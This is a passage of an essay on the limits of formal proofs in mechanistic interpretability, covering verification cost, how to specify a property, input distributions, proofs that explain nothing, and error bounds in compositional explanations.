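The most obvious objection is that verification can take too much computation. Verifying networks that replace negative values with zero is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and Hadad and colleagues accept that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Ladner and Althoff's guarantees for GPT-2 involve much larger networks, but each covers only a single layer.

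Gross and colleagues reply that proofs are hard to scale because large models are hard to understand. This is only partly convincing. They understood how their transformers find the largest number, but the proofs that required the least compute guaranteed only about 30% accuracy. If the remaining noise has no structure, there may be nothing more to understand about it, and the bound will stay loose.

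Another difficulty is stating what to prove. "Names the largest number" has an exact definition, but "gives no harmful advice" doesn't. Even for the digit classifier, no definition of agreement is obviously right, and the choice affects the size of the proven circuit. The circuit averages 15.8 neurons if the correct class's score must stay within 2 of the original, 12.0 if the correct class must keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 if every class's score must stay within 4.

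A bound on accuracy also depends on how often each input occurs. If a proof certifies 95% of all sequences and users send only sequences from the other 5%, it guarantees nothing about the answers they receive. Gross and colleagues can recalculate the bound for a different distribution, but this requires knowing that distribution. They also treat the model's calculations as exact in their proofs and leave the effect of rounding on a real computer to future work.

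A proof about behaviour need not explain anything. Brute force gives the best possible bound without revealing the mechanism. Requiring a short proof helps because it forces the researcher to find some regularity, but the regularity may be only that a matrix has small entries. Gross and colleagues noticed that the attention scores rise almost linearly with the size of the number, which is one of the more informative facts about the model. They say their proof didn't need this fact, so an automated search for short proofs could have succeeded without finding it. They also say that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

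### What a commuting diagram leaves to prove

In compositional interpretability, combining the explanations of a model's parts must give the same result as translating the function of the whole model into human terms. The two routes then form a commuting diagram. This condition specifies what has to match, but it does not supply a proof that it does. For a trained network, somebody still has to establish the match by checking every input, running a verifier or reasoning about the weights.

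Even then, the researcher has to prove something about the explanation itself. If an explanation's output is always above 1, and the network's output is always within 0.1 of it, then the network's output must be above 0.9. This conclusion doesn't follow if the researcher has measured the 0.1 only on a sample or as an average.

A researcher who proved that every component stays within the tolerance Gauderis and colleagues allow could use the limits on how errors grow to derive a guarantee for the whole network, but that guarantee may be too loose to be useful. In the transformers that find the largest number, treating the four attention matrices as separate parts gave an error limit of 43, when the actual error was 1.85. Treating them as one part gives the exact figure but requires the multiplication that the shorter proof was meant to avoid.
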